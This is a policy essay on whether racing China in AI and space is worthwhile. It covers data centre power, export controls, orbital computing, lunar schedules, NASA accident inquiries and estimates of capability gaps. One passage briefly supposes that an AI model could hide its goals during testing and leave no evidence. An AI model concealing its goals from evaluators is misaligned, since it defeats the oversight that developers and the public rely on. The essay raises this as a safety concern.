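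Plentiful power helps with one of Huawei's problems. Its chips do about 40% as much work per megawatt as those in Colossus 2, though a country with spare electricity can use more of it. If Horinger had as much power as Colossus 2 and used Huawei chips, it would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of Colossus 2's compute. But that one data centre would need about 630,000 chips, more than two-fifths of what Huawei will make in 2026.

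The Horinger site isn't using all the power it could. Cottier and Bye estimate that its four completed AI buildings, one of which hasn't opened yet, could supply 286 MW to computing equipment. Epoch AI expects the site to use only 216 MW even after that building opens, because companies in the area have reportedly filled only about 76% of their racks. A chip shortage is an obvious explanation, though weak demand could also leave racks empty.

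Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. It also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre by compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024. American companies have held that record despite the permits and queues.

China's spare power would become much more valuable if China could get the chips to use it. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China would have little trouble powering them. The American advantage in data centres therefore depends heavily on export controls.

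### Bills, ballots and dirty air

Many Americans do not want a data centre near them. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

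The worry about bills is reasonable, because a large data centre may need new power plants and lines, and if a utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for a company's growth. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) describes the permitting bill as forcing data centres to pay their energy costs, and the administration says the law will keep data centres from raising household bills. Anthropic had also argued that developers, not ordinary customers, should pay for new transmission lines.

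Data centre builders have answers to some of the other complaints. Anthropic expects the building programme to create tens of thousands of jobs, and says the most advanced cooling systems no longer rely on water. Residents may fairly reply that most of the jobs will last only until construction is finished.

Air pollution is harder to address while developers are in a hurry, because gas turbines are one of the quickest ways to get power without waiting for a grid connection. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports that climate and environmental groups are split over the new law. Quicker permits help wind farms and the power lines they need, as well as gas plants. Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026) notes that the bill also divided Democrats.

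Supporters of speed have reason to worry about opposition to data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) argues that the United States will keep its lead only if politicians and technology companies win public support for the infrastructure. Winning that support is probably a better approach than telling people that China builds faster, because someone whose electricity bill has gone up may not care who has the best model. Federal law also leaves local officials with many ways to refuse new data centres.

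Local votes are one obstacle. The IEA also expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth, along with delays in connecting to the grid. It says planned projects in Texas and northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that developers will not build all of them.

### Whether the money lasts

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on building computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of US GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Investors have begun to doubt that the companies will earn it back. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 5.5% and ended the day about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds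 doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) mentions worries about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

AI companies can point to growing demand. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. This suggests it needed more compute than it had arranged in advance, which would be surprising if the industry had built far too much. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and it can pay for this only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly.

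A financial crash would slow American AI development without anyone choosing to slow it for safety. Companies would still have the chips they had already installed, so China would not overtake them immediately. But the companies would have less money for the next generation of data centres, and perhaps for safety work too.

### What allies could add

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They want democracies to pool their land, power, capital and supply chains. Most allies currently have little to pool. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than New Carlisle, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI sites.

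A financial model that includes construction costs, taxes, power prices and delays ranks countries by their appeal to data centre builders. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, mainly because large projects there move fastest. Germany, which has the longest delays, ranks last. The order is quite sensitive to speed. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India saved a year, it would rise from fifth to second.

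A government that wants data centres will therefore usually gain more from quicker grid connections than from tax breaks. The finding also complicates the idea of a democratic coalition, because the Emirates are not a democracy, yet a company that followed only the model would build there before almost anywhere in Europe. War is also a risk, and a delay of a year and a half caused by fighting in the Middle East would put the Emirates fourth.

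Allied data centres would add to the West's compute only if there were enough chips to fill them. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a new site in Finland may mostly take chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas. That would still help if the site in Texas had no power to run them.

### China's account of its own strategy

Chinese state media present the country's energy policy as a success of central planning. Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026) describes Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme the government outlined in 2021. Most users of digital services live in the east, but land and energy are cheaper in the west, where a data centre costs 50–70% as much to build and run. The government therefore steers model training and data storage west and keeps services that need a quick response near their users.

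The programme has led to a lot of construction. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in the region's city of Ulanqab. According to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), the campus gets more than 80% of its electricity directly from renewable sources, and Envision plans 2 GW of capacity there and says the site can support a million processors.

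A data centre with room for a million processors may not hold that many. A million would be two-thirds of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the Chinese sites they examined closely were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The Chinese government can impose the strategy's burdens more easily than an American government could. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages at Horinger to make way for the data centres. Coal also supplies about 70% of the power used by China's data centres, according to an IEA estimate that *Beijing Review* itself cites.

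The magazine writes that "even the most advanced chips are useless without a reliable power supply". This is true, but power supply is a bigger problem for America than for China.

### Whether faster building makes AI less safe

Building power stations quickly makes AI more dangerous only if the extra electricity lets companies develop more capable models before they know how to control them.

The two parts of Anthropic's 2025 report offer a useful way to separate measures that are worthwhile at any pace of AI development from those mainly meant to speed it up. A country that had decided to develop AI slowly would still want transmission lines, transformers, trained electricians and shorter grid queues, because they would help factories and electric cars as well as data centres. Special treatment for a few 5 GW training sites would mainly serve to produce more capable models sooner. The two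 categories overlap somewhat, since a company can also use a data centre built for inference to run AI systems that do AI research.

A government could let companies build data centres quickly and still limit how they use them. Amodei's proposed law, for example, would hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards, however much compute its developer owned. Meanwhile, the developer could use its data centres to serve customers or do safety research. Large sites are also hard to hide, as Cottier and Bye's example of cooling towers shows, which would make compliance easier to check.

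But in practice the building programme makes a slowdown harder. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing needs new products to pay for it, so it has a strong reason to resist any rule that delays them. A larger stock of chips would also make the race faster if an agreement collapsed, which is Forethought's objection to Plan A.

Governments could deal with part of this by attaching conditions to the help they give. In January 2025 President Biden signed an order that offered federal sites for AI data centres, but required developers who built there to secure their laboratories and evaluate the national-security risks of the models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July but kept the idea of offering federal land. Developers want fast permits and grid connections so badly that many would probably accept safety conditions to get them, and this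 would delay the United States very little.

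## Whether the same argument holds in space

People who want the West to hurry in space usually have one of four things in mind: satellites, data centres in orbit, a return to the Moon, or the best sites for a lunar base. All four depend on rockets, but the risks and the reasons for hurrying differ.

### Satellites and launches

Armies use satellites to communicate, find targets and guide weapons. Ukraine's forces have relied heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, which could help missiles find American ships in a war over Taiwan.

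The United States is far ahead in launches. SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month in 2025 (van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*), while China launched about 90 rockets of all kinds all year. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) lists SpaceX's 50th Starlink launch of 2026 on 30 May, or one every three days. More than 10,000 Starlink satellites are now in orbit. China plans two constellations of more than 10,000 satellites each, Guowang and Qianfan, but had launched only a few hundred of those satellites by early 2026.

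SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, could widen the gap. It put satellites into orbit for the first time in September, and in November the launch tower caught the returning ship, as Kennedy (2026) notes in *Is Starmind Realistic?*.

Speed has worked well for SpaceX partly because its Starship test flights carry no crew. The company has lost several Starships, worked out why, and flown again within months. Early satellite operators also get first pick of radio frequencies. The case for speed is therefore fairly strong for satellites, and the main danger is collisions in crowded orbits.

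### Data centres in orbit

Companies that propose data centres in orbit hope to avoid the wait for permits and grid power on Earth. A satellite that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight.

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's request to launch a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) also lists a Blue Origin plan for 51,600 satellites, Google's Project Suncatcher and a project by the Chinese company Adaspace.

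Very little computing capacity exists in orbit yet. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites that process data in orbit, and that November the American start-up Starcloud launched one carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. SpaceX's first design, AI1, would have up to 150 kilowatts of solar power. Schock (2026) reports in *Starmind AI1* that prototypes will fly in 2027 at the earliest.

The FCC requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035. At 100 kW each, 100,000 satellites would supply 10 GW, about a sixth of what the IEA expects data centres on Earth to add by 2030. SpaceX hopes to go much faster than these deadlines require. Musk predicted in October 2025 that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

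**Launch costs.** Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives a simple test of whether that could be true. Leaving out communications and operations, an orbital data centre can compete only if

(*L* + *B*) × *m* ≤ *C*

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the cost of power equipment, cooling and buildings on Earth at $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt. If a spacecraft needs about 40 kilograms for each kilowatt delivered to the chips, building and launching it must together cost no more than $250–1,000 a kilogram to match that. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,400 a kilogram.

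Starship may eventually bring launches down to $200 a kilogram. That would leave $50–800 a kilogram for building the spacecraft, compared with roughly $1,000 a kilogram for a new airliner. Musk assumes a much lighter design, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The table shows how much the lighter design matters for a 1 GW data centre.

| Spacecraft mass per kilowatt | Launch bill at today's Falcon 9 price | Launch bill at $200 a kilogram |
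|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | $34 billion | $2 billion |
| 40 kg (Turyshev) | $136 billion | $8 billion |

A complete 1 GW data centre on Earth, including chips, costs $35–60 billion, according to van Berkel. Its electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year, so free sunlight saves little by comparison. Avoiding the delays on Earth would be worth more.

**Heat.** Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A perfect radiator sheds

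*P* = *A* × *σ* × *T*<sup>4</sup>

where *A* is its area, *T* its temperature in kelvin and *σ* a physical constant. At 350 kelvin (77 °C) that is about 850 watts per square metre. Real radiators do worse, partly because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Turyshev estimates that 1 megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 of solar panels, together somewhat more than a football pitch. An orbital version of Colossus 2, at 946 MW, would need about 2.4 square kilometres of radiator.

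Hotter radiators can be much smaller. Raising the temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin cuts the area by about a third, but the chips have to be hotter still, which makes them less efficient and shortens their lives. SpaceX plans a 110-square-metre radiator for AI1, but the satellite would need 375 square metres by Turyshev's ratio if it used all 150 kW. Radiating from both sides would close part of that gap. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips out behind the solar cells, so that the same panel collects power, computes and sheds heat. Cooling is therefore probably solvable, though the solution adds mass.

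**Repair.** Musk says his satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* that robots would have to do about 400 jobs a year for each megawatt. About 70 would deal with failed or worn-out parts, and most of the rest would replace outdated ones. The work would require about 6.6 tonnes of supplies per megawatt each year. If those needs grew in proportion, a 1 GW site would need 6,600 tonnes a year, and launching them would cost $1.3 billion even at $200 a kilogram. Running a 1 GW data centre on Earth costs about $0.9 billion a year in total.

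The alternative is to let satellites fail and launch new ones. If each lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or nearly 550 a day, to keep a million working. Old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. In a simulation that van Berkel describes, 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C, and Musk hopes to launch at least 100 times that much. Astronomers also object, but the FCC ruled that harm to astronomy or the environment was outside its jurisdiction.

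Even a cheap orbital data centre would be poorly suited to training frontier models. On Earth, dense cabling lets thousands of racks of chips exchange data quickly, whereas each satellite would have laser links to perhaps four or six neighbours. Van Berkel concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training on Earth. Orbital data centres might therefore help a country get its AI widely used in the 2030s, but they are unlikely to determine which country has the best model this decade. America already has the rockets it would need to benefit if Musk is right about costs.

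### The Moon

The most useful lunar sites are near the south pole. Some crater floors there are always dark and hold ice, which could supply water, oxygen and rocket fuel. A few nearby ridges get sunlight for most of the year. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory, but it also calls for them to avoid harmful interference with one another's work, so whoever builds on a sunlit ridge first could ask others to keep their distance.

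This worry lies behind the American plan for a lunar reactor. In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to prepare a 100 kW nuclear reactor for launch by 2030. He warned that if China and Russia put one on the moon first, they could declare a keep-out zone. Trump endorsed the 2030 date in an order that December. The reactor would power a base through the two-week lunar night, though 100 kW is only enough for about 80 American homes.

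NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman wants to land astronauts on the Moon before China does and before Trump leaves office in January 2029. In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, Isaacman (2026) blamed "institutional inertia" and misplaced priorities for making the race closer than it needed to be. The table combines NASA's schedule with China's, taken from Smith (2026), *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon*.

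| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Four astronauts flew around the Moon (Artemis II) | Tests of the Moon rocket and the capsule's escape system |
| 2027 | Astronauts practise docking with landers in Earth orbit (Artemis III); uncrewed lunar landing | Uncrewed capsule flight in Earth orbit |
| 2028 | First crewed landing (Artemis IV), perhaps a second | Uncrewed lunar landing |
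| 2029 | | Uncrewed rehearsal of the whole mission |
| By 2030 | | First crewed landing |

Both schedules are tight. Sauers (2026) reports in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* that Artemis III is about three months late and that Isaacman called a summer 2027 launch the "best-case scenario". Blue Origin, which is building one of the two American landers, lost a New Glenn rocket in an explosion this year. China officially aims to land before 2030, which leaves little time after a rehearsal in 2029.

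NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire, thinks the American plan for landing on the Moon should be re-examined. Smith (2026) describes its concerns in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*. The landers have to refuel in space, which nobody has yet done with the super-cold propellants they use. Officials told the panel that fuelling one lander would take 22 launches, though Musk says six to eight. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing first, and that lander has to restart its engine but does not have to take off and return to lunar orbit. A crew would then have to land and take off near the pole, among steep slopes and long shadows.

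China's lander has to do more before it carries anyone. Wang Xiang, the programme's deputy chief designer, told state television that his team tries to fly every crewed mission "in an unmanned state first" (David, 2026, *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*). The uncrewed lander will take off from the Moon and dock again with the capsule. But China apparently plans no crewed practice flights like Artemis II and III, so its programme isn't more cautious in every respect.

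The panel also praised Isaacman, particularly for turning Artemis III from a landing into a docking test. He and the panel both want NASA to fly regularly, but they disagree about how much NASA should test before it lands people.

### What the accident inquiries found

Seventeen people have died in three NASA spacecraft, and the inquiries give schedule pressure a different weight in each case.

In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Their capsule was full of pressurised oxygen and flammable material, and they could not open the hatch in time. The review board found poor design and workmanship and said the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The board said little about the schedule, but Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his staff they had been "too gung ho about the schedule".

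The inquiry into Challenger, the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, put much more weight on schedule pressure. A rubber seal in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. This push cut into crew training and left the agency short of spare parts. The Rogers Commission, which ran the inquiry, concluded that depending on the shuttle had created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate".

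In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. NASA had promised to complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date. The investigation board thought this pressure might have influenced managers' decision to keep flying after an earlier foam strike, and it listed schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident.

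Managers already knew about the scorched seals and the loose foam. They had gradually come to see the damage as acceptable because earlier crews had come home safely, and a deadline gave them another reason not to stop and investigate.

These inquiries are better evidence about deadlines than about races, because no foreign rival was close to overtaking the shuttle in 1986 or 2003. NASA felt pressure from its customers, its budget and its own promises, and pressures like these would remain even if a race ended.

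### The race that worked

Supporters of speed can reply that racing the Soviet Union got Americans to the Moon eight years after their first astronaut flew. NASA also took a large risk in December 1968 by sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without a lander, partly because it feared that the Soviets would get there first, and the mission succeeded. Isaacman cites the nine months from Apollo 7 to the first landing as a model, and says NASA must not imagine that "more time, more money, and flying less" make its work safer.

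His nine months begin after Apollo's longest delay. NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, though it kept testing rockets without crews. During that time, engineers redesigned the capsule to have a quick-opening hatch and far less flammable material. Apollo was also well funded. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in 1966, compared with less than half a percent today. The race helped secure that money, which is a point in favour of racing.

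The Soviet Union was racing too. In April 1967 it launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 although uncrewed test flights had gone badly, and he died when the capsule's parachute failed. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four launches.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

When a rocket fails, everyone can see it. The danger is mostly to the crew, and engineers can look for the cause before anyone flies again. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and for almost 30 after Columbia. An AI developer may not notice a serious fault until millions of people are using the model, or may never notice it.

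In other ways AI is easier to test than a rocket. A developer can run a model millions of times before releasing it and correct many faults within days, so haste is likely to do less harm in AI than in spaceflight when the errors are ordinary. Hidden failures, which worry Kokotajlo, are harder to deal with. Before Challenger, NASA had found scorch marks on the seals of used boosters recovered from the sea, but a model that hid its goals during testing might leave no such evidence.

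## How large the American lead is and what it is worth

American developers have built every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Those figures stop at the end of 2025, and tests from 2026 mostly put the gap at between four and eight months.

### Turning scores into months

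The ECI puts dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method. A statistical model jointly estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so researchers can compare two AI models that were never given the same tests.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A gap of *g* points is therefore worth

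12 × *g* / 14 months

so seven points is about six months. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, for example, it scored 144.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0. The formula turns that difference into eight months.

Another method is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. OpenAI's o3 passed V3.2's score of 144.6 in April, seven and a half months before V3.2 came out. The two methods agree well here but often don't, because scores jump when companies release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that counting from the nearest higher-scoring American model makes the gap too short, while counting from the nearest lower-scoring one makes it too long, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores.

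The number of months that a point represents also changes with the speed of progress, so the gap can widen in points while it shrinks in months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. But progress at the frontier sped up this year. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored a year earlier, and at that rate 8 points is less than five months.

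None of these figures is precise to the month. Epoch AI's range for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a gap equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate.

In April, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests to put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That is a gap of six months, though it varies greatly by subject.

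| What the test measures | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

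All the models get nearly full marks on the maths test, so it can no longer show which is ahead. PortBench is hard, and CAISI keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on the questions. The Chinese model scores about half as much as the American one on PortBench.

There is good reason to distrust gaps given as percentages, since a gap of 3% on an easy test may represent half a year of progress. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

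In hacking, the AI ability that matters most to armies, a Chinese model can be far behind its American rivals and its successor can quickly catch up. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither model got through the hardest one. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, and it thinks the four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held.

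### What the scores leave out

Testers mostly see models that companies have released. On 4 December Anthropic published a chart that included three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Chinese companies presumably hold models back too, but if they hold back less, the real gap is larger than the gap between public models. This matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use its best model for research without releasing it.

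Scores also don't measure use. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China cares more about practical applications, and that dozens of its companies can build competitive models while three companies compete at the American frontier. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025. Within a year the series handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so that share is weak evidence of what big companies with long contracts use.

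China leads in robotics. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. A country six months behind in language models but with far more robots may get more out of AI in its factories.

### How a lead leaks

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is probably the cheapest way to catch up because it avoids much of the trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers can ban such accounts, but they can't prevent all copying because paying customers have to be able to read the answers.

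A rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished model, and one that steals designs saves years of engineering. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit Chinese firms.

A great deal of know-how spreads through published papers and public data, without anyone breaking a rule. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, anyone using the 2025 methods and data could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so the figure for large models may be quite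 different.

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI specialists moving to America. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can use the finished model. For now, this helps American developers at least as much as Chinese ones, because most of the best open models are Chinese.

Competitors can sometimes reproduce an advance once they know it works. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length before answering greatly improved its results, but did not explain how it trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same.

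American companies have become more secretive in response. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy protects the American lead but makes outside safety checks harder to trust.

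### Whether American speed widens the gap

Leaks mean that the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. Suppose American developers gain *g* points a year, Chinese developers gain *h* points a year through their own work, and leaks close a fraction *k* of the remaining gap each year. The gap stops changing once both sides are moving at the same speed, and the lead is then

(*g* − *h*) / *k* points, or (1 − *h*/*g*) / *k* years

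The numbers in the table are invented, except that the first row roughly matches the present.

| | *g* | *h* | *k* | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today | 14 | 7 | 1 | 7 points, 6 months |
| America doubles its speed | 28 | 7 | 1 | 21 points, 9 months |
| America slows to three-quarters speed | 10.5 | 7 | 1 | 3.5 points, 4 months |
| Leaks fall by half | 14 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 points, 12 months |

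Doubling America's speed adds three months to its lead, but it also doubles China's speed, because China has more to copy. At this rate of leakage, the lead would never exceed a year, however fast America went. Halving the leaks lengthens the lead more than doubling America's speed does, without requiring anyone to build AI faster.

The record fits this picture. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. If Chinese developers had been working alone, the gap should have grown a lot, but they stayed within months of the frontier. They also spent more and hired more people over those years, so leaks cannot fully explain how they kept up.

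The calculation would fail if the leading company's AI began to do most of the research and the company kept that AI to itself. The company would then speed up while leaking less to its rivals, and the gap could widen quickly. People who expect a decisive advantage have this case in mind.

### What export controls have done

The United States tries to slow China mainly by restricting its access to chips. Companies need a licence to sell China chips that exceed performance limits set by the Commerce Department. The rules also apply to foreign factories that use American technology, so the Taiwanese company TSMC cannot make advanced AI chips for Huawei. Other rules cover chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has never delivered one to China.

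The controls have also had gaps. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed just under the limits, smugglers moved stronger ones through third countries, and Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres. The US government has changed its policy several times too. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the rental route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. As of early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

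The rule seems to worry Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months because of the controls and a crackdown on distillation. These are predictions about a rule that is two weeks old. A company might also exaggerate the damage to get the rule relaxed, or play it down to reassure investors.

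DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That is perhaps the best evidence that export controls slow China's progress, since it came from someone they were meant to hold back. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

The case against controls is that they give Chinese chip makers guaranteed customers. Companies that could buy Nvidia's chips would have little reason to put up with Huawei's, and each company that switches helps Huawei improve its software. There are signs that companies are switching. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials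 held back H200 chips when America first allowed their sale, which suggests that Beijing already valued self-reliance over quick access.

China's government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American export controls of 2022. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, and selling China chips now would not end it. The better argument for selling is that Nvidia earns money from it. On balance, the controls look worthwhile if the next few years are critical, but much less so if the contest lasts until 2040, by which time China may well make all the chips it needs.

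### Compute against algorithms

All this assumes that the lead depends mainly on compute, but Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company now wants AI laws to apply from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because they could otherwise miss capable models.

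China has enough compute to train a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, and developers usually get around 40% of that. Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so it could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks.

Chinese developers have also done well with less compute. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only five ECI points lower. OpenAI's own models show how much a new training method can help. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training, yet scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. Much of the difference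 came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good answers.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better algorithm takes many experiments. One training run may fit into five weeks at Horinger, but the thousands of trials that precede it would not, and the same chips also have to serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting companies to spending 15% of their compute on improving capabilities from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) by about a year. Such a cap would have little effect if experiments needed little compute.

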